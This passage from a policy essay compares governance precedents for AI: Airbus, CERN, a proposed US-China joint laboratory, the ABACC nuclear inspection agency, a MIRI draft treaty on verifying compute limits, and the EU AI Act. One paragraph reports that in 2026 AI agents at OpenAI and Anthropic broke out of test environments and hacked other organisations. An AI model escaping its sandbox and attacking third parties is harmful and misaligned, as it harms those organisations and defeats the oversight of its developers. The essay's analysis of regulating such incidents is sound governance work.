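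Airbus's division of labour would be hard to reproduce in AI development. Airbus can assemble wings from Britain and fuselages from Germany in France, but three countries cannot each train a third of a model and then combine the parts. Tan and colleagues would instead divide the work by stage, with some members doing pre-training and others testing, adapting or running the models. These stages are not equally desirable, because the country with pre-training would get the largest data centres and many of the best engineers.

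Governments will push for their own companies. The proposal cites Gaia-X, a European cloud project that fell into infighting, and to address the problem it would set no permanent national quotas. This would probably produce better models, but ministers would lose the assurance that made Airbus attractive to them, which was knowing what their countries would get for the money.

### The Blueprint for bridge powers

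*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), the memo whose figures on world compute appear above, lists CERN, Airbus and the Human Genome Project among the earlier international collaborations that a new partnership could learn from. Its 29 authors come from many institutions, among them the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Paris Peace Forum, and include Hoos and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The memo proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" with a few central facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and other computing sites spread among the members. Following CERN's example, members would contribute in proportion to their means, though a country could give chips, data or researchers as well as money, and its rights to use the models could depend on how much it gave.

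The case for pooling AI development rests on the high fixed cost of training a model. Training costs the same however many countries use the model. The cost of running it grows with use, so each country can pay for its own users. If ten countries each train a similar model, together they spend about ten times what one shared model would have cost to train.

The paper is less convincing on talent. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that bridge powers could bring many of them home. But the figure counts anyone who works in or comes from such a country, so it would include a French scientist who has spent twenty years in California and may not want to leave.

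They were also optimistic about timing. They counted on five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027, but the EU was still inviting bids in the summer of 2026. The partnership does not appear to exist yet. EFAI carries out part of the idea, but all seven of its founding governments are EU members. It therefore leaves out Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, whose resources were much of the reason for looking beyond the EU.

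### Whether pooling brings enough scale

The most serious objection to all these plans is that even a large group of middle powers may be too small. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. These figures extrapolate from past trends, and the Blueprint also mentions a much higher forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of $5–10 billion per run by 2026. A frontier laboratory also needs several runs and many failed experiments for each model it releases. EFAI's entire starting fund would pay for about one leading run at the lower estimate for 2026.

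CERN's way of raising money is a poor match for the fast-rising costs of frontier AI. A steady budget over decades suits a physics laboratory because its tunnels and magnets stay useful for a long time. The Blueprint assumes that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold a year, and CFG puts the growth in the cost of developing frontier models at 3.5-fold a year. Over three years, these rates would multiply costs by about 14 and 43 respectively. An AI laboratory with a fixed annual budget would fall behind even if the budget was generous at the start. To keep up, its members would have to agree to pay much more every year, before they had seen much in return.

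Supporters reply that matching American spending is unnecessary. Abecassis and colleagues note that Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and Juijn and colleagues hope to "topple the game board" with methods that the big companies neglect. A new method might make scale less important. But if EFAI discovered one and published it, as its commitment to open science suggests it would, American and Chinese companies could adopt it within weeks and run it on far more chips. Airbus had less of this problem, because a competitor that understood the A300 perfectly would still have needed years to build a rival aircraft.

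Keeping the method secret would preserve the lead for longer, but it would make the laboratory look less like CERN and more like the companies it was supposed to improve on. The laboratory would still bring some benefits even if it never reached the frontier. Juijn and colleagues point out that it could rent out its chips, and Abecassis and colleagues expect it to train engineers and give governments more technical knowledge. Governments could probably get most of these benefits for much less than €30 billion.

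Middle powers could also use open models, which anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues estimate in one passage that these models lag the best closed models by more than six months, and in another that they lag by three. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the lag was about three months by December 2026. A country that can accept a short delay may see little reason to pay for a laboratory.

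The Blueprint's best answer is that the supply of open models could stop. When open models become dangerous enough, the governments of the countries that produce them may forbid their release, and everyone else would have to buy access on whatever terms they were offered. A joint laboratory would insure its members against this. This is a stronger argument than the promise of matching the leaders, and it justifies a smaller institution, because the members would need only enough people and chips to build a decent model if they were cut off, rather than the best model in the world.

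### A joint laboratory for the United States and China

All the plans above leave out the United States and China. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that these two countries build the world's best AI laboratory together. They suggest merging the talent of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that might be called OpenSeek.

They start from the danger of the race. If both countries believe the winner will have unassailable military power, the one that falls behind has a reason to attack before it is too late. They think arms control, the usual answer to such races, would fail for AI. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools or hospitals, but a country that stops developing AI gives up new medicines and economic growth along with the weapons, because the same models provide all of them.

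Their alternative depends on software being *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. If the United States gave China a copy of its best model, it would still have the original. Copying costs almost nothing, so the country that was behind could catch up at once, and neither would gain a decisive advantage by being first.

A simple promise to share models would not be credible, because each country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it, and it would offer the highest pay and the most chips. If it really was the best laboratory in the world, each country would know that membership gave it access to the best models. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries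 would also split *inference compute*, the computing power used to run finished models, roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib add that a joint laboratory could be more careful about safety. In a race, each side fears losing the lead if it is cautious, but researchers in a joint laboratory would have no equally strong competitor to worry about.

#### Secrets and secret projects

This plan would require companies and governments to stop guarding their frontier models from their main rival. Goldstein and Salib accept this, arguing that leaks between rivals are useful when the aim is for both to advance together. That is a fair point about the laboratory's own research, but American and Chinese staff would also know about their own countries' chips and security systems. Intelligence agencies on both sides would see the laboratory as an excellent place to recruit informants.

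The bigger problem is that each country could still run a secret project. The proposal's answer is that the joint laboratory would have the best people and the most chips, so a secret rival would be weaker. But the secret project could build on the joint laboratory's work, because its government would receive every model and method the laboratory produced. It could then use its own chips to develop the next improvement. Getting ahead would take only a small step beyond what both countries already had, and would be easier the more the laboratory shared.

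Private companies make joint development even harder. A merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek would leave out Google, Anthropic and many Chinese developers. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, money that the US government doesn't control. To keep the joint laboratory ahead, Washington would have to outspend those companies, absorb them or limit what they could do.

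#### The division of compute

The argument about copying applies to models but not to the chips that run them, because China and the United States cannot use the same chip at the same time. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, and it is why they want compute to be split equally. They say that a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival would gain little from having the same model, since it could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

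An equal split of inference chips, however, would bring back the bargaining that sharing software was supposed to avoid. If these chips are distributed like AI compute in general (about 72% American and 10% Chinese, on Epoch AI's estimate), the United States would have to give China the use of more than 40% of its chips to make the two equal. It could instead let China buy chips until it caught up, but American export controls are meant to prevent that. Either option would be a large and visible sacrifice for the leading country, whereas sharing a copy of its software would only end its lead.

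The plan had no apparent support from either government in late 2026, and Belfield, as mentioned earlier, rejects the idea of a joint project.

#### Limits before a laboratory

These problems suggest that the two countries would have to agree on limits to AI development outside the joint laboratory first. Suppose they agreed that nobody else could train a model above a certain size, and had some way to check compliance. A secret project would then be a violation that the other side might detect, and private companies could not overtake the laboratory by spending more. Without such limits, the laboratory would be competing with other developers.

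Supporters of starting with a joint laboratory could argue that limits are the hardest thing to negotiate, and that scientists who work together might build the trust needed to agree on them. CERN gives this argument some support, since it brought French and German physicists together before their governments had settled many other questions. But CERN could do this because its work threatened no one. A laboratory for the most powerful AI would work from the start on the technology that made the rivals afraid of each other.

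A smaller joint laboratory that worked only on safety might fit CERN's example better. American and Chinese researchers could study how to test models or contain them, and publish what they found. Neither country would have to share its best model or divide its chips. The laboratory would not end the race. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the two governments would still argue about what to include. But they could set up the laboratory without first solving the problem of secret projects.

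### Catching up and restraint

Countries that pool their resources to catch up with a leader do not need the leader's consent. They mostly want the same thing, and if one of them drops out, the rest can continue. They need not limit what any member does alone, since a member with its own successful programme may be a better partner. CERN and Airbus both worked this way, and so would EFAI, the Public AI Company and the Blueprint's partnership.

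Pooling can restrain a rivalry only if it includes the rivals and reduces what each can do outside the common institution. France wanted West Germany in the coal and steel community because it feared Germany, and a community of only France and the Benelux countries would not have restrained Germany. A "CERN for AI" made up of middle powers would be no more able to restrain the United States and China than Airbus was to restrain Boeing. It might even speed up the race slightly by adding a competitor. Goldstein and Salib propose the right members for restraint, but they rely on a laboratory's success to do what would normally take enforceable limits.

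Catching up can lead to restraint later, because a leader has more reason to bargain with a serious competitor. In 1992, when Airbus had been in business for 22 years and had taken a large share of the market, the United States and the European Community agreed to cap direct government support at 33% of the cost of developing a new airliner. The agreement lasted until 2004, when the United States withdrew and took its complaint about Airbus subsidies to the World Trade Organization.

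## The Argentine-Brazilian nuclear inspection agency

Rivals can also restrain each other without pooling production. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that neither was diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each country kept its own reactors, enrichment plants and research. Euratom also inspects nuclear plants, but its founders exempted the French weapons programme, whereas Argentina and Brazil both gave up nuclear explosives. ABACC may be the closest precedent for an AI agreement that begins with only two powers.

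### From the dam dispute to the Guadalajara agreement

In the mid-1970s neither Argentina nor Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil had been under military rule since 1964, and the Argentine armed forces seized power in 1976. The two countries were also quarrelling over the Paraná river, where Brazil was planning the Itaipu dam with Paraguay. Argentina feared that the dam would take water from its own project downstream. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025), a history based on archives and interviews, shows how this dispute blocked nuclear cooperation. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister set out the benefits of cooperation in a memorandum. President Ernesto Geisel wrote on it that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their "pending issues", including Itaipu.

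Proposals also came from outside the region. West Germany, which was about to sell Brazil eight reactors, suggested a South American version of Euratom called SUDATOM. In 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentina liked Findley's plan, but Brazil wanted neither proposal.

On 19 October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels that let both dams go ahead, and in 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. But the armed forces of both countries were also running secret nuclear programmes outside international inspection, both of which included work on explosives.

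The Falklands (Malvinas) war of 1982 helped change military thinking in Argentina and Brazil. Brazil was officially neutral, but it took over Argentina's consular work in Britain, gave the Argentine navy logistical help and made it harder for British warships to refuel on its coast. Afterwards both countries rewrote their military doctrines to prepare for threats from outside South America instead of a war with each other.

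Defeat in the Falklands War brought down Argentina's military government, and Raúl Alfonsín became president in 1983. Brazil returned to civilian rule under José Sarney in 1985. That November the two presidents declared at Iguaçu that their nuclear programmes were peaceful, and they set up a joint working group. Sarney visited Argentina's secretly built enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's at Iperó in 1988.

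Trouble with the Brazilian military kept Sarney from going further. His successor, Fernando Collor, ended the armed forces' secret programme, and in September 1990 he threw a spadeful of lime on the intended nuclear test site in the Amazon. Collor and the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, signed the agreement creating ABACC at Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. On 13 December the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party agreement, which took effect on 4 March 1994 and opened all nuclear activities in both countries to the IAEA as well. Later in the decade both countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they had long condemned as discriminatory.

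The negotiators first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. Marco Marzo, now ABACC's secretary, recalled that they changed their minds because any anomaly an inspector found could cause a conflict between the two governments. A separate agency could deal with the problem first. The agency would also be a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, and one Brazilian safeguards expert compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. Brazilians distrusted the IAEA, partly because they feared industrial espionage.

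### An inspection from declaration to report

In 2025, ABACC had 98 inspectors and 75 facilities under safeguards, and it carried out 119 inspections. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that its budget is about $5 million a year, split equally between the two countries. Each country's inspectors inspect the other country's plants. They have regular jobs in their own countries' nuclear industries and work for ABACC only during missions. One of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that this gives them an advantage over IAEA inspectors, who may not know a plant's technology in detail.

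According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each country first declares the design of its plants, and inspectors visit to check the declaration. The country then reports every change in its stock of nuclear material, for instance monthly, and lists all the material it physically holds, usually once a year.

If a Brazilian fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 300 kg and ships out 250 kg, its books should show 1,050 kg. Argentine inspectors audit the records, count and identify the containers, and measure the material inside without opening them. They also check the seals and surveillance cameras, and take samples for closer analysis. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so the samples may go to one in Argentina. If the inspectors find only 1,046 kg, the missing 4 kg is called "material unaccounted for".

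A small gap is normal, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. The inspectors look for the cause, then return to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro and write a report. ABACC sends its assessment to the Brazilian authorities. If ABACC finds the explanation inadequate, it can carry out a special inspection, with access to more information or places. The IAEA coordinates its visits and equipment with ABACC but has to reach its own conclusion. If the IAEA found that a country had broken the agreement, it would refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action, as *Governing dual-use technologies* explains.

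ABACC's 2015 annual report found no sign of diversion. The system has therefore worked well in ordinary use, but it has not had to deal with a government determined to cheat.

It also has two weak points, naval fuel and the detection of secret plants. Brazil has long been developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and the four-party agreement has a special clause for naval fuel. A government that wants to use safeguarded material in a submarine must inform ABACC and make clear that this does not conflict with its other obligations. As for secret plants, many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, recognised the four-party agreement as an alternative to the Protocol. At ABACC's thirtieth anniversary, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, praised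 the agency but added that the two nuclear programmes had grown and "would benefit from a commensurate safeguards approach", according to an IAEA account. He was presumably asking for more access.

### Why the two countries agreed

Scholars disagree about what brought the rivals together, and some stress the role of scientists. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director whom Dunlap interviewed, said that trust grew among engineers and technicians before it reached political leaders. Brazilian engineers and officials visited an Argentine power plant in 1973 and 1974, when relations were poor, but Geisel's note on the memorandum suggests that such contacts could achieve little while the dam dispute lasted. They were more useful later, when the technical staff drafted the common accounting rules in about a year. Marzo already knew his Argentine counterparts from a training course.

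Others stress democracy, but the chronology only partly supports them. Military presidents settled the dam dispute and signed the nuclear agreement of 1980, and Brazil's generals helped Argentina in 1982. Only civilian presidents opened the secret plants, and even Sarney could not agree to regular inspections while his armed forces resisted. Civilian control over the military may have mattered more than elections.

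Outside pressure gave both countries a motive for mutual inspection. After India's nuclear test in 1974, exporters tightened their rules, and Canada, one of Argentina's main nuclear partners, became stricter with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alfonsín's government hoped that mutual inspection would reassure other countries without requiring Argentina to join a treaty it thought unfair. Economic need was probably another motive, since both countries wanted foreign technology, and Menem and Collor wanted closer ties with the rest of the world. Their governments were founding Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, at about the same time. It is hard to say whether economic cooperation helped produce the nuclear agreement or both came from the same improvement in relations.

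These explanations are compatible, but the order of events is more informative than any one of them. By 1991 the two countries had settled their main dispute, stopped planning for war with each other and toured each other's secret plants. Luers's *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone* likewise describes ABACC as the product of an earlier shift from rivalry to cooperation. Inspection made the existing trust more durable and convinced outsiders. This counts against the hope that inspectors could make the United States and China trust each other while their wider relations remain hostile.

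### Whether other rivals could copy it

Brazil's ambassador said at a 2015 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty that ABACC could be a model for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. ABACC has also had a technical cooperation agreement with a South Korean institute since 2006. But it is still the only nuclear inspection agency run by two countries.

The two directors whom Dunlap interviewed in 2014 disagreed about whether ABACC's system could work elsewhere. Orpet Peixoto thought that parts of it could work even in the Middle East, while Fernández Moreno was more doubtful. They agreed on what had made ABACC possible: compatible technical systems, confidence between the two countries' politicians and soldiers, and willingness to accept strict inspections. Such willingness is rare. More than a hundred countries belong to nuclear-weapon-free zones, but these zones usually require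 less strict inspections than ABACC does.

Dunlap considers the Middle East and Korea poor candidates because one side has nuclear weapons and the other does not. He wonders whether India and Pakistan, which both have them, might do better. Their equal status would help, but ABACC's inspectors check that no material goes to weapons, whereas inspectors in India and Pakistan would have to work around two existing arsenals. The United States and China are in a similar position with AI, because each already has advanced systems that the other fears.

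No writer on AI appears to have proposed ABACC as a model. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews nuclear inspection at length but mentions Brazil's arrangements only in a footnote. *Arms control trigger mechanisms* (Schwab) considers only agreements signed by the United States, Russia or China, which excludes ABACC. ABACC is a more useful precedent than the superpower treaties for inspecting a mainly civilian industry, because those treaties mostly limited weapons that the parties already had.

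### A draft agreement between the United States and China

The most detailed published scheme that starts with two AI powers comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

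The United States and China would form an Executive Council, with a veto for each. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, monitor their use and update the detailed rules. Other countries could join the treaty, and the Council could later admit some of them as members.

The MIRI treaty would limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. Countries would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Because better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits, the treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods. Its members would have to give up much more than Argentina and Brazil did, because the treaty would stop the main line of AI development,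 while Argentina and Brazil gave up nuclear explosives but kept developing nuclear technology.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

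Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist. They sketch a gradual route in which the two governments first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential information each year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and only later test inspections and agree on limits. This part of the plan most resembles ABACC. Baker also recommends starting with a limited system, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. But Argentina and Brazil took almost twelve years to get from the dam settlement to the Guadalajara agreement, and few people working on AI expect to have that long.

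### Which inspection steps work for chips and data centres

Declarations and accounting carry over best to AI chips. Under the MIRI draft, each country would register its chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them and don't have to allow for weighing errors. Seals, cameras and checks on a building's design would also work much as they do in a nuclear plant.

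But a correct count does not show how the chips have been used, since a banned training run doesn't change the number of chips. Baker also sees no obvious equivalent for the stray particles that nuclear inspectors collect by wiping surfaces. Scher and colleagues propose that operators declare what their chips are doing and that the technical body rerun some of the work to check. Instruments would measure electricity use and network traffic. Inspectors could also require slow connections between chips, which would allow companies to run finished models but make large-scale training impractical.

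ABACC averages fewer than two inspections per facility each year, which would be far too few to enforce the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. By the MIRI team's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in less than three hours, so inspectors or instruments would have to be there all the time, as the draft requires. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centres need not cost more than nuclear inspection, but they assume that devices built into the chips do much of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues think reliable versions of these devices are still two to five years away.

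Secret sites are a problem for both technologies. Baker finds that the IAEA's older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared nuclear facilities, and that tips from national intelligence agencies led to most of the later discoveries. A group of 100 H100s is much harder to spot than a giant data centre, and it could reach the banned level in about four months. Argentina and Brazil reduced this problem by revealing their secret plants before regular inspections began. The United States and China could begin the same way, with visits to sites each already suspects, but neither would know how many smaller ones remained.

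ABACC's use of inspectors from the other country would be harder to copy. These inspectors are useful because they work with the same technology at home. In AI, the equivalent would be American and Chinese engineers inspecting each other's data centres. Under the MIRI draft, any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body would have access to all the code and data. Inspectors could not take away storage devices, but they could remember valuable ideas, whereas nuclear inspectors can usually do their work without learning much about valuable designs. The draft's ban on new training methods would reduce this risk, because approved runs could use only techniques on a permitted list and should therefore contain fewer secrets worth stealing. Without that ban, companies would have a strong reason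 to keep foreign inspectors out.

Military sites would need separate treatment, like Brazil's submarine fuel. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive data centres. They admit that other members might see this as unfair.

The MIRI draft differs most from ABACC in how it handles suspicious findings. Argentina and Brazil put an agency between themselves so that an anomaly would not immediately become a dispute between governments. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would give the US and Chinese governments everything it learned, unfiltered, and each government would also run its own checks. Scher and colleagues are probably right that neither government would rely on an international agency alone. But an ambiguous reading from one data centre would reach both governments at once, before anyone had found out whether the equipment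 was faulty. It might be better to give the technical body a day or two to investigate first, at least when the suspected breach was small.

A country that still had doubts could ask for a challenge inspection of any suspected site. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so as long as the United States and China were the Council's only members, each could veto an inspection of itself. By contrast, ABACC can decide on its own that a country's information is inadequate, and the IAEA independently checks ABACC's work. The drafters could fix this veto problem fairly easily by denying the inspected country a vote.

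The Security Council would be harder to replace. If Argentina or Brazil broke the four-party agreement, the IAEA could refer the case to the Council, where neither country has a veto. The United States and China both have one. The MIRI draft lists sanctions as a first response to a serious violation and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres. These threats might work against a smaller country. Between the two founders, the United States and China, they would amount to a threat of war between nuclear powers, and each would have to decide whether a suspicious data centre was worth that risk.

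## The European single market, ASEAN and the Council of Europe

In most regional cooperation, governments agree on rules and apply them at home, without jointly controlling an industry or sending inspectors into each other's plants. The European Union (EU) backs its single market rules with a court that members have to obey. The Council of Europe, an older and larger organisation separate from the EU, writes treaties that bind the states that ratify them. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) relies mainly on guidance and on promises that no court enforces.

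The European Union, ASEAN and the Council of Europe have all produced texts on AI, which show how regional bodies approach the subject. Neither the United States nor China is a member of any of them, so their rules can restrain the leading AI powers only if those rules spread beyond their own regions.

### How the single market makes and enforces rules

The six members of the coal and steel community agreed in 1957 to free the rest of their trade, and by July 1968 they had abolished the tariffs between them. National rules still kept many goods out. German law, for example, required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, which excluded cassis de Dijon, a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany had to admit it. If a company lawfully made and sold a product in one member state, the others generally had to let it in unless they had a strong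 reason, such as public health, to refuse. This principle, called *mutual recognition*, meant that governments did not have to agree on common standards for every product.

European governments needed a common standard for some products, such as dangerous machinery. Agreeing on one was slow because since 1966 they had in practice let any member veto a decision it considered vital. The Single European Act, which took effect in July 1987, introduced majority voting for most single-market laws, though not for taxes. Governments had planned to pass nearly 300 laws by the end of 1992, and they passed most of them in time.

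A single-market law now needs the votes of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the EU's population, and blocking one takes at least four governments. In the coal and steel community, France and West Germany could block anything if they acted together. Today even Germany, France and Italy together cannot, although almost half the EU's people live there. A government that might be outvoted has a good reason to compromise. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind systems such as ChatGPT and proposed codes of conduct instead. They won some concessions, but the binding rules stayed, and all 27 governments approved the AI Act in February 2024.

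If a government fails to apply an EU law, the Commission sends it a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes it to the Court. At first the Court could only declare that the government had broken the rules, but since 1993 it has also been able to fine a government that ignores its judgment. Companies can also rely on EU law in their own national courts without waiting for the Commission.

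### The single market as an exemplar for AI

*Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020), a paper for the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, examines the single market as one of eleven precedents for AI governance. The others include the Outer Space Treaty and a timber certification scheme. Greenspon compares them by how far private organisations take part, how hard it is to enter the regulated activity, how much national security is at stake, and how easily anyone can avoid the rules. Little national security is at stake in the single market, and its rules are hard to avoid because a country that rejects its standards will find many neighbouring markets closed to its products.

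The paper also adapts a trilemma from the economists Dani Rodrik and Lawrence Summers, in which countries can fully achieve only two of three goals: international integration, national sovereignty and democratic control. If countries give up integration, each writes its own AI rules, and a Korean facial-recognition program needs expensive changes before anyone can sell it in Sweden or Brazil. If they give up democratic control, they may compete for AI companies by dropping rules their voters want. The single market's members instead gave up some sovereignty to have common rules.

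Greenspon concludes that AI resembles the single market in its need for common standards but differs in the actors involved and in its importance to national security. Another difficulty is that software has no obvious country of origin, so a company in a strict country could quietly buy AI services from a lax one. In 2020 the existing agreements on AI were only statements of principle, so a country lost nothing by staying outside them.

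The point about security is the most serious. Governments can accept an outside ruling on liqueur because they lose little if it goes against them. Members also sometimes leave even when they have a lot to lose. Greenspon cites a poll in which over 90% of British voters wanted to stay in the single market, but Britain left it at the end of December 2020, the month the paper appeared.

Countries without a common court might do better to follow another of the eleven exemplars, the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Since 2017 Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have accepted a single auditor's report on whether a manufacturer meets their requirements. Each country keeps its own standards, and the auditor checks them all in one visit. Middle powers could test AI models in the same way. The United States and China probably could not, since each would have to trust an auditor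 with the details of its best models. Greenspon observes that the medical scheme works partly because medical devices rarely affect national security.

### What the EU AI Act makes uniform

The AI Act is a single-market law, based on the treaty article that descends from the majority-voting clause of 1987. According to its preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, different national rules could fragment the market. The Act applies in all 27 EU countries without separate national laws. It bans a few practices, such as using manipulative systems that cause serious harm, and sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Chatbots have to identify themselves to users as AI.

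The AI Act's rules on *general-purpose* models, which can perform many different tasks, are the important part for frontier AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

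The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding documents, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, and ordering a provider to reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). So far the AI Office has mostly preferred technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough (CADE Project, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*).

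The first serious test came quickly, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

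It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the companies had not meant to test their agents on anyone else's computers. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents might still count as a failure of risk assessment. If they don't, the Act does not cover some of the greatest dangers, because a model powerful enough to escape can do so before it goes on the market.

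### Seven years from draft to full application

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, when the leading public language model was GPT-3. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations. They reached agreement in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026, more than five years after the draft. The EU took this long even though it already had a court, a voting rule and an executive with decades of experience, all of which the United States and China would have to create or do without in an agreement on AI.

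The rules on high-risk systems are taking even longer. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the reason was that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

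Lawmakers passed the amendment in about eight months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) shows that they used it for more than postponement. They gave the AI Office powers to inspect companies' premises and added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU can evidently change its AI law fairly quickly when its governments and parliament agree. It was harder to turn general requirements into tests that engineers could run and to find officials to check the results. Any AI treaty would need both the tests and the officials, so negotiators would do well to start on them before they finish the text.

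### How far the EU's rules reach

The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever based, including Chinese and American companies. This also answers part of Greenspon's worry about the origin of software, because a provider's duties depend on where it sells a model, not where it trained it. The Maritime Labour Convention, an older example in the same paper, works similarly. Member countries enforce its minimum working conditions on every ship that enters their ports, including ships from countries that never joined.

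The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on foreign companies the "Brussels effect". If it costs more to make a separate European version of a product than to follow European rules everywhere, a company will follow them everywhere. AI companies have begun to adapt. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and that Anthropic plans a tool for detecting its watermarked text. People outside Europe can read those summaries too. The benefits of safety testing should spread even more easily, since a company that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw in a model before selling it in Europe has no reason to sell the flawed version elsewhere.

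A company can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models that handle images, citing uncertainty about European regulation. The EU's influence on other governments is also easy to overstate. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, has a category much like the EU's high-risk systems, and South Korea probably borrowed some of it from the EU. But China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's labelling rules applied.

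The Brussels effect works on companies that want European customers. It gives the EU little hold over a foreign government, or over a company that uses its best model only in its own laboratories abroad. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The members exempted the part of the technology that rivals fear most from the common rules, as they did with the French bomb under Euratom.

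Some governments outside the EU follow single-market rules they had no vote on. Norway and Iceland have done so since 1994 and Liechtenstein since 1995, because their companies need the market. The United States depends on it much less and can retaliate. President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

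A treaty could bind governments that the AI Act does not, but only if they choose to join. The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 member states and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In May 2024 it adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part in the negotiations, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

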